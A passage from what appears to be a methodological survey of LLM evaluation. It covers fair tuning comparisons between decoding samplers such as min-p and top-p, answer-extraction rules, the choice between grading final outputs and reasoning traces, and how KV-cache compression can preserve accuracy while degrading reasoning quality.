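Suppose, in another invented example, that a new method scores 66%, 68%, 70%, 72%, 74% and 78% with six configurations, and an older method scores 71% and 75% with two. The paper reports the two best scores, 78% and 75%, and a 3-point lead. To compare the methods after two attempts each, list all 15 pairs of the new method's configurations, take the higher score in each pair and average them:

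(68 × 1 + 70 × 2 + 72 × 3 + 74 × 4 + 78 × 5) / 15 = 74.0%

The multipliers count the pairs in which each score is the higher one. With two attempts each, the older method leads by 1 point.

Each pair has to contain two different configurations. Allowing the same one to be drawn twice would give 73.6%, which is too low. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that the original estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one.

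Schaeffer and colleagues applied the same idea to GSM8K. They ran nine small open models, each before and after instruction training, with plain sampling, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), top-p and min-p. They ran each sampler at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and the three samplers other than plain sampling also had six settings each. After averaging over three random seeds, they randomly drew N configurations for each sampler and recorded the best score. They repeated this 150 times for each N from 1 to 100. The experiments took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics cards.

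Min-p's lead disappeared when each sampler was tested with the same number of configurations. In a blog post about the critique, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. The min-p developers objected that the prompt format, which came from their own published notebook, suited only Llama models. A rerun with standard prompts gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did best on two Gemma 2 models.

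The sweep shows which sampler can reach the highest accuracy. Many models scored highest at low temperatures, where all samplers behave much alike, so a benefit confined to high temperatures would hardly affect the result. The sweep also measured only accuracy, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had compared accuracy and diversity together and found that min-p offered the better trade-off on Mistral 7B. They tested 20 configurations of each sampler, so unequal tuning can't explain that result.

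Trying the same number of configurations for each method doesn't guarantee equal tuning either. The lowest top-p value in the sweep was 0.7, which would still keep nine unsuitable tokens at temperature 2 in the example above. Khanbayov and Kurban argue more generally that nobody has shown that matching the number of settings makes two samplers comparable.

### The developers' reply and later tests

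Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in response. They added the missing ratings, replaced the top-p score with the higher one and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They also removed "clear" from the published abstract's claim of a "clear preference" for min-p in the human ratings, but they kept their main conclusion.

They also ran a second human study. The software in the first had dropped tokens before applying the temperature, which they say hid much of min-p's advantage. The new software applied the temperature first, and participants read one full story per setting. These are the average quality ratings:

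| Sampler | Temp. 1 | Temp. 2 | Temp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.95 | 7.20 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 1.23 |
| Min-p at 0.05 | 7.33 | 6.03 | 1.27 |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 7.57 | 7.50 | 5.80 |

At temperature 2, lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0.9 raised top-p's rating by 6 points and brought it almost level with min-p, so the setting mattered far more than the choice of sampler. At temperature 3, only min-p at 0.1 still produced readable text, but the study didn't try a lower top-p value, which might also have worked.

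Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p clearly leads only where the stories are worse than those at temperature 1. Nguyen and colleagues accept that absolute quality can be lower there, but they value coherence at high temperatures because it allows more varied text. The evidence for this added variety is in doubt. The study's highest diversity rating is 7.80, for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the published data that it should be 5.80.

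An independent test supports parts of both positions. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran 13 open models on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six models scored 17 to 38 points lower on MMLU-Pro at 1.3 than at 0.7, mostly because their responses hit the token cap or never stated an answer. He tested truncation samplers on four of these six, and every sampler recovered accuracy at 1.3. In another test of three models at temperatures up to 2.0, accuracy collapsed at a higher temperature with min-p than with top-p.

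On six models that kept their accuracy, no truncation sampler clearly improved on plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. But with only 50 questions per task, La Rosa can't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. He also used one recommended setting per sampler, so the test doesn't show how top-p would have done at high temperatures with more tuning.

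The same argument has begun over a newer sampler, which has no setting to tune. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) introduced it, and Schaeffer objects in a 2026 essay, *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, that the paper's main results compare it with each rival at a single default setting. When Tan and colleagues tried more settings on one model, top-p at 0.4 scored 0.264 on their measure of accuracy across temperatures, and p-less scored 0.267. Schaeffer sees this as evidence that the advantage came from unequal tuning. But a method that works without tuning saves users from searching for a good setting. A plot of expected best score would show this benefit as a lead at one configuration that shrinks as more settings are tried for the rivals.

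### Choosing settings on separate questions

If both methods get the same number of attempts, they have a similar chance of a lucky score, but both best scores are still too high. To remove this bias, the tester can split the questions into two parts, choose each method's configuration on the first and report its score on the second. If all 17 configurations have a true score of 50%, the winner might score 53% on the first part, but it will average 50% on the second.

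A fair test needs separate questions for tuning and testing, and the same number of tuning attempts for each method. Even with separate questions, trying 17 configurations is more likely to turn up a truly better one than trying two. The tester has to set the test questions aside until the choice of configuration is final, because going back to try another configuration after seeing the results would turn those questions into tuning data.

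Splitting the questions also leaves fewer for the final comparison, which makes small differences between samplers harder to detect. In eight comparisons on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, Khanbayov and Kurban found accuracy gaps of at most about 2.4 points. They reduced the noise by making both samplers generate the same text until one drew a token that the other excluded. Even so, they estimate that detecting a 1-point difference between min-p and top-p would take about eight answers per question on all of GSM8K, 32 on MATH-500 and 210 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

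## Grading only the final output

Even when two methods have the same token budget, decoding settings and amount of tuning, the tester has to choose which part of their text to grade. Most tests of reasoning models grade only the final output, not the reasoning trace. This is usually fair to models whose traces differ in length or aren't public, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

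### From a response to a score

Grading takes four steps.

1. The program separates the trace from the final output. Open models usually close the trace with a special marker, and some commercial interfaces return it in a separate field.
2. It extracts the answer from the final output, for example by looking for the words "Final answer:" or a boxed expression.
3. It normalises the answer and compares it with the reference, so that 18, 18.0 and "18 dollars" count as the same number.
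4. If it finds no answer, it applies a rule for missing answers.

*SEPAL* (2026) describes the second step in detail. The program deletes the trace, searches for explicit answer markers near the end of the response, takes the last match, and records an invalid result if nothing matches. During development, the researchers found that their rule for yes-or-no questions was too narrow. They corrected it for every method and rescored the affected saved responses. Generating new responses for some methods would have given those methods another random draw.

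Testers disagree about how to grade missing answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong because following the requested format is part of the task. The grading instructions in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) give unanswered questions their own label and count a response with conflicting answers as wrong. Responses cut off by a token cap raise the same issue, which the section on output caps covers.

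### When the extractor favours one model

Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's responses to all 1,319 GSM8K problems and scored it with three extraction rules.

| Rule | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a fixed marker (four hash signs) | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign | 720 | 54.59% |

The text was the same under every rule. The third rule often picked up intermediate arithmetic, and the second missed answers that didn't follow the marker. A tester who used the first rule for one method and the third for another could report a 36-point gap between identical responses.

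Lyu's rescoring showed that using the same rule for every model doesn't solve the problem if the models write their answers differently. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and asked each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They compared pattern-based scores with the verdicts of a large grading model, which agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 judgements. The table shows how far off the pattern-based scores were for some of the models.

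| Model | Task type | Error in accuracy (points) | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | Up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Mathematics | −10.3 | Up 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Mathematics | −10.8 | Up 0.4 |

An error of about 10 points hardly matters for a ranking if most models share it, as the last two rows show, but uneven errors can change it. Llama-3 70B lost 29.0 of its 30.4 points because the program couldn't find an answer. For Qwen-3 32B on multiple choice, the program nearly always found an answer, but the exact comparison with the reference rejected many correct ones. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, while human graders put Qwen ahead.

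Some multiple-choice tests avoid extraction by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, but this can be just as uneven. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on MMLU when it wrote out its answers and 21.1% when the program read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, where the prompt format didn't reliably put the letter. The difference between the two scores was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

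A more careful extractor removes much of this error. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* asks for boxed answers but falls back on common phrases such as "the correct answer is B". The researchers inspected 160 responses where the improved extractor still found nothing, and only two contained a valid answer. The rankings hardly changed with the improved extractor, so uneven extraction isn't inevitable, but it takes a check like this to know whether it has occurred.

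The other remedy is a grading model that reads the response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small one, with 210 million parameters, which matched the reference verdicts on 93.7% of answers to the MATH benchmark, compared with 73.3% for pattern matching. The same large model supplied both its training labels and the reference verdicts, so part of the agreement comes from that shared source.

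A grading model should see only the final output if that is what the tester means to grade. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, tested this by accident. Two versions of a system gave word-for-word identical answers to 100 questions, and the grading model's input differed only in the trace. The grading model scored five of the answers differently, and all five differences favoured the same version. A merely inconsistent grader would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time, so this is suggestive at best. In the same run, one version led another by 1.53 to 1.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, but both scored 1.37 when the researchers regraded the answers without the traces.

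### Why testers leave the trace out

For many commercial models, testers can't see the complete trace. Nous Research compared the length of the text it received from mid-2025 models with the number of tokens it was billed for. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, which is normal for complete text. Google's Gemini models returned about one, which suggests a condensed version of the trace. OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's returned about 0.3, and the length of the text didn't increase with the number of tokens billed, so it was probably a summary. A test that gave credit for the contents of a trace would have compared complete traces from some models with summaries from others.

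Complete traces also differ greatly in length. On one competition problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and gpt-oss-120b used 268. A longer trace has room for more candidate answers, and if the tester accepts any correct answer in the trace, each candidate counts as a guess.

An invented test has 100 questions with four options each. Model K answers 60 correctly without guessing. On the other 40, its trace contains one option chosen at random, which it submits. Model L answers only 40 correctly without guessing. On the other 60, its trace contains three different options chosen at random, and it submits one of them.

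| Invented scores | Final answer only | Any answer in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Model K | 60 + 40 × 1/4 = 70 | 60 + 40 × 1/4 = 70 |
| Model L | 40 + 60 × 1/4 = 55 | 40 + 60 × 3/4 = 85 |

K is better by 15 points when only the final output is graded, but L appears better by 15 points when answers in the trace count. L's user receives only one of the three options and can't tell which to trust.

A program that searches the trace for the right answer can even find it where the model proposed no answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives the example of a problem whose answer is 5 and a trace that mentions "5 apples". The researchers use such a search to study when answers first appear, and they make false matches less likely by including only questions where the model's final answer was correct.

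Grading only the final output can still allow extra guesses. The final-answer check in *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, counts a target number as correct if any value in the final answer matches it, even a value given for a different quantity. A model that lists several results in its final answer therefore has more chances to match.

### Voting over answers from the middle of a trace

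Ignoring the trace could also waste useful information. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) found that the most common answer reached from intermediate points of a trace is often better than the trace's final answer. They had the model write a complete trace with greedy decoding. They cut it wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" signalled a new thought, had the model continue from each cut to a new answer, and took the most common one.

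They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, among them QwQ-32B and two of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The largest gains over the final answer were 13.3 points on the 2024 problems and 10.0 on the 2025 problems. With 30 problems in each set, these are gains of four problems and three. There were also two losses, of two problems for DeepScaleR and one for QwQ-32B. (The paper also states that the vote never replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one, which can't be true of all the experiments if accuracy fell in two of them.)

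The model generated the intermediate answers in additional calls, so these results don't show that final-output grading undervalues a model. Suppose a 6,000-token trace is split into 20 equal parts and each continuation ends where the original did. The continuations then take 57,000 tokens, so the whole procedure uses 63,000, as many as 10 or 11 complete traces. The method is a variant of self-consistency whose samples share their beginnings. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary vote among ten independent samples, but Hammoud and colleagues compared it only with the single original answer.

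The token cap also favoured the vote. Each call could generate up to 8,192 new tokens, so a trace that reached the cap without an answer counted against the baseline, while a continuation from late in that trace got another 8,192. Zeng and colleagues found that a cap of this size was too low for some models on AIME, so some of the vote's gain may come from the extra tokens that let traces finish.

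The spread of the intermediate answers may be more useful than the vote. A model's continuations mostly agreed on problems it got right and varied more on those it got wrong. The spread could help a user decide which answers to check, though measuring it takes as many tokens as the vote.

### Early decisions and abandoned answers

Carlon and colleagues compared effort settings by stopping the trace and forcing an immediate answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence to study intermediate answers. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

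That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Excluding changes that soon reversed, the answer changed on about 1% of questions about which software tool to use, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 77% of problems with numerical answers. On harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the last change.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, similarly found across several model families that the model's probability for its eventual answer often jumped in a single step, well before the end of the trace, and then stayed high. Stopping at the jump shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no effect on accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU from the model's activations long before the text showed which answer it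 would give.

These findings partly support final-output grading, because if the answer has usually settled by the end, the final output represents the model's conclusion well. They don't prove that the text after the answer settled was useless, since a check that confirms the answer looks the same as padding in these measurements.

Models sometimes reach a correct answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every step of a reasoning trace and recorded whether any of those answers was correct.

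| Model | Benchmark | Final answer right | Right at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% |

They describe the last column as the accuracy of a model that stops at the best moment. But finding that moment requires the answer key, as they acknowledge, so the column shows the accuracy a tester would get by crediting any correct answer along the way. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 steps, and each step was another chance to be right. Some of the 33-point difference therefore comes from model L's guessing advantage.

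Caldarella and colleagues argue that lucky guesses aren't the main cause. If they were, abandoned answers should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a random change is more likely to hit the right option. In their main experiments, models that also read images went on to abandon their answers to 11% of the multiple-choice questions they had solved and 24% of the open-ended ones. The open-ended questions may have been harder, though, so this doesn't settle how many of the early answers were luck.

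Stopping the image-reading models as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps, a rule that works without the answer key, recovered none of the gain and lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) explains that stopping helps only when the current answer is more likely to be right than the one the model would eventually give, so a better rule can't rely on an estimate of either probability alone.

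### Correct answers without valid support

The main objection to grading only the final answer is that a method can preserve the answer but damage the reasoning behind it. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) tested this with eleven ways of compressing the KV cache. Ten evict entries, as described in the section on cache compression. The eleventh, KIVI, keeps every entry but stores each number in 2 bits instead of 16.

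In a design called fixed-trace replay, Qwen3-8B first wrote a complete reasoning trace with its full cache. The researchers then loaded the same question and trace for each method, compressed only the part of the cache that held the trace, and let the model write its final output from there. Every method therefore started from the same reasoning, and differences could arise only in what the model wrote after the trace. If the model had written a separate trace under each method, a worse result could have come from worse reasoning or from forgetting good reasoning.

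They measured accuracy, the share of correct answers whose visible reasoning was not fully correct (as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.0), and resistance to a false claim. To test resistance, they inserted a wrong answer at the start, middle or end of the trace and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same.

A researcher checked the judge by grading 400 responses independently and agreed with it on 94.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.89. A second person graded 50 of the responses and agreed with the first on 96%. The standard was strict. In one disputed response, the judge passed the reasoning but the human failed it because the model had placed a calculated body mass index of 18.13 in the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9, even though its final result was right.

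All the eviction methods kept 256 entries of the trace. The median AIME trace had 11,850 tokens, so the methods discarded about 98% of its entries. They discarded about 96% on GPQA Diamond and 80% on MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical calculations with shorter traces. Ai and colleagues chose a small cache because the methods were hard to tell apart with larger ones. SnapKV had the highest AIME accuracy of the ten eviction methods.

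| Benchmark | Cache | Accuracy | Correct answers with faulty or missing reasoning | Answers unchanged by a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–26 | Full | 67.4% | 4.3% | 92.8% |
| AIME 2024–26 | KIVI, 2-bit | 67.4% | 4.5% | 90.7% |
| AIME 2024–26 | SnapKV | 50.0% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Full | 57.7% | 42.3% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | KIVI, 2-bit | 58.8% | 55.5% | 92.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | SnapKV | 56.7% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
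| MedCalc-Bench | Full | 43.8% | 6.2% | 96.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench | KIVI, 2-bit | 44.0% | 8.6% | 92.1% |
| MedCalc-Bench | SnapKV | 40.0% | 13.3% | 64.9% |
| RULER questions | Full | 78.9% | 13.4% | 71.3% |
| RULER questions | KIVI, 2-bit | 64.3% | 17.6% | 63.9% |
| RULER questions | SnapKV | 59.5% | 29.0% | 52.8% |

GPQA Diamond is the clearest example of damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. SnapKV lowered accuracy there by only 1 point, but the share of its correct answers without fully valid reasoning rose from 42% to 77%. On AIME, accuracy fell by 17 points, so a tester who looked only at answers would have noticed a problem but underestimated it.

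Ai and colleagues also looked only at AIME problems that the model got right with both caches and for which the full-cache reasoning was valid. The reasoning was no longer fully valid in 64.8% of these cases with SnapKV and 4.2% with KIVI. On AIME 2026, the ranking of methods by accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by quality of reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The correlation was only −0.20 on GPQA Diamond, too weak to mean much with so few methods, and it was positive on the other two benchmarks.

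The measure of faulty reasoning includes responses that give no reasoning. LagKV, another eviction method, scored 57.9% on GPQA Diamond, but 90% of its correct answers failed the check because, the researchers explain, the model gave its prediction without any justification. That is a loss if the user sees only the final output. A user who also has the original trace can still read the reasoning there, since compression removes cache entries and leaves the text intact.

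KIVI did little harm on AIME and MedCalc-Bench, but it lost 14.6 points of accuracy on RULER and its reasoning on GPQA Diamond got worse. The researchers conclude that keeping every token matters more than keeping full precision. Memory confounds the comparison on AIME, because storing numbers in 2 bits takes at least an eighth of the memory of the trace's full cache, while eviction kept only about a fiftieth of the cache. MedCalc-Bench is a fairer test because eviction kept about a fifth. The best eviction method, AdaKV, still held its answer against a false claim only 68.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for KIVI, so the conclusion has some support at similar memory.

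Compression in actual use often begins while the model is still reasoning. Ai and colleagues tested this end to end on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 with a cache of 2,048 entries, eight times the earlier size. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 26.7% with SnapKV and HeadKV, 23.3% with AdaKV and 6.7% with StreamingLLM. SnapKV and HeadKV each produced eight correct answers, none with faulty reasoning. The damage was visible from the final answers alone, and the hidden gap seen in the AIME replay did not appear, though there were few correct answers to check.

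On GPQA Diamond, StreamingLLM reduced end-to-end accuracy from 57.6% to 17.2%. SnapKV, HeadKV and AdaKV each reduced it by about 12 points, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose from 23.7% to between 25.3% and 31.1%. The uncompressed model's share had been 42.3% in the main experiment, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The evidence for the large hidden losses is therefore strong only for a system that compresses a finished trace before writing the answer.

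### Which questions need the trace

Grading only the final output is enough to show which method gives more correct answers for the same number of tokens. This covers most of the comparisons in the earlier sections, and it is the only option that treats models with hidden and visible traces alike. It also suits users who can check an answer directly.

The answer alone isn't enough when someone has to approve the reasoning. A doctor checking a dose calculation needs the right patient values and formula as well as the right number. Correct answers can come with poor reasoning even without compression. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct mathematics answers had reasoning scores of 3 or less on a 10-point scale. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a frontier model that had to count 198 items abandoned its tally at 93 but still gave the correct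 answer, writing that it would "settle on 198".

Grading the trace can't replace grading the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) identifies which steps lead to a model's conclusion and finds that most erroneous steps aren't among them. Marking down every trace that contains a mistake would therefore penalize many responses in which the model noticed the mistake or never used it.

To find out when a model reached its answer, or whether further reasoning helped, evaluators need the trace and repeated forced answers. These questions are separate from whether the reasoning is valid. *Drop the Act* (2026) points out that a valid proof can keep repeating itself long after the answer is clear, and that a short trace that stops as soon as it has the answer can be invalid.

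Testers who need to check reasoning across providers can ask each model to show its working in the final output and grade that too. *EngTrace* does this for engineering problems, and its checks ignore any reasoning text that the provider returns separately. This gives every model the same chance to justify its answer. Grading the working tests whether the written justification is sound, which is what a reader needs to verify the result, but the model may have reached the answer another way.
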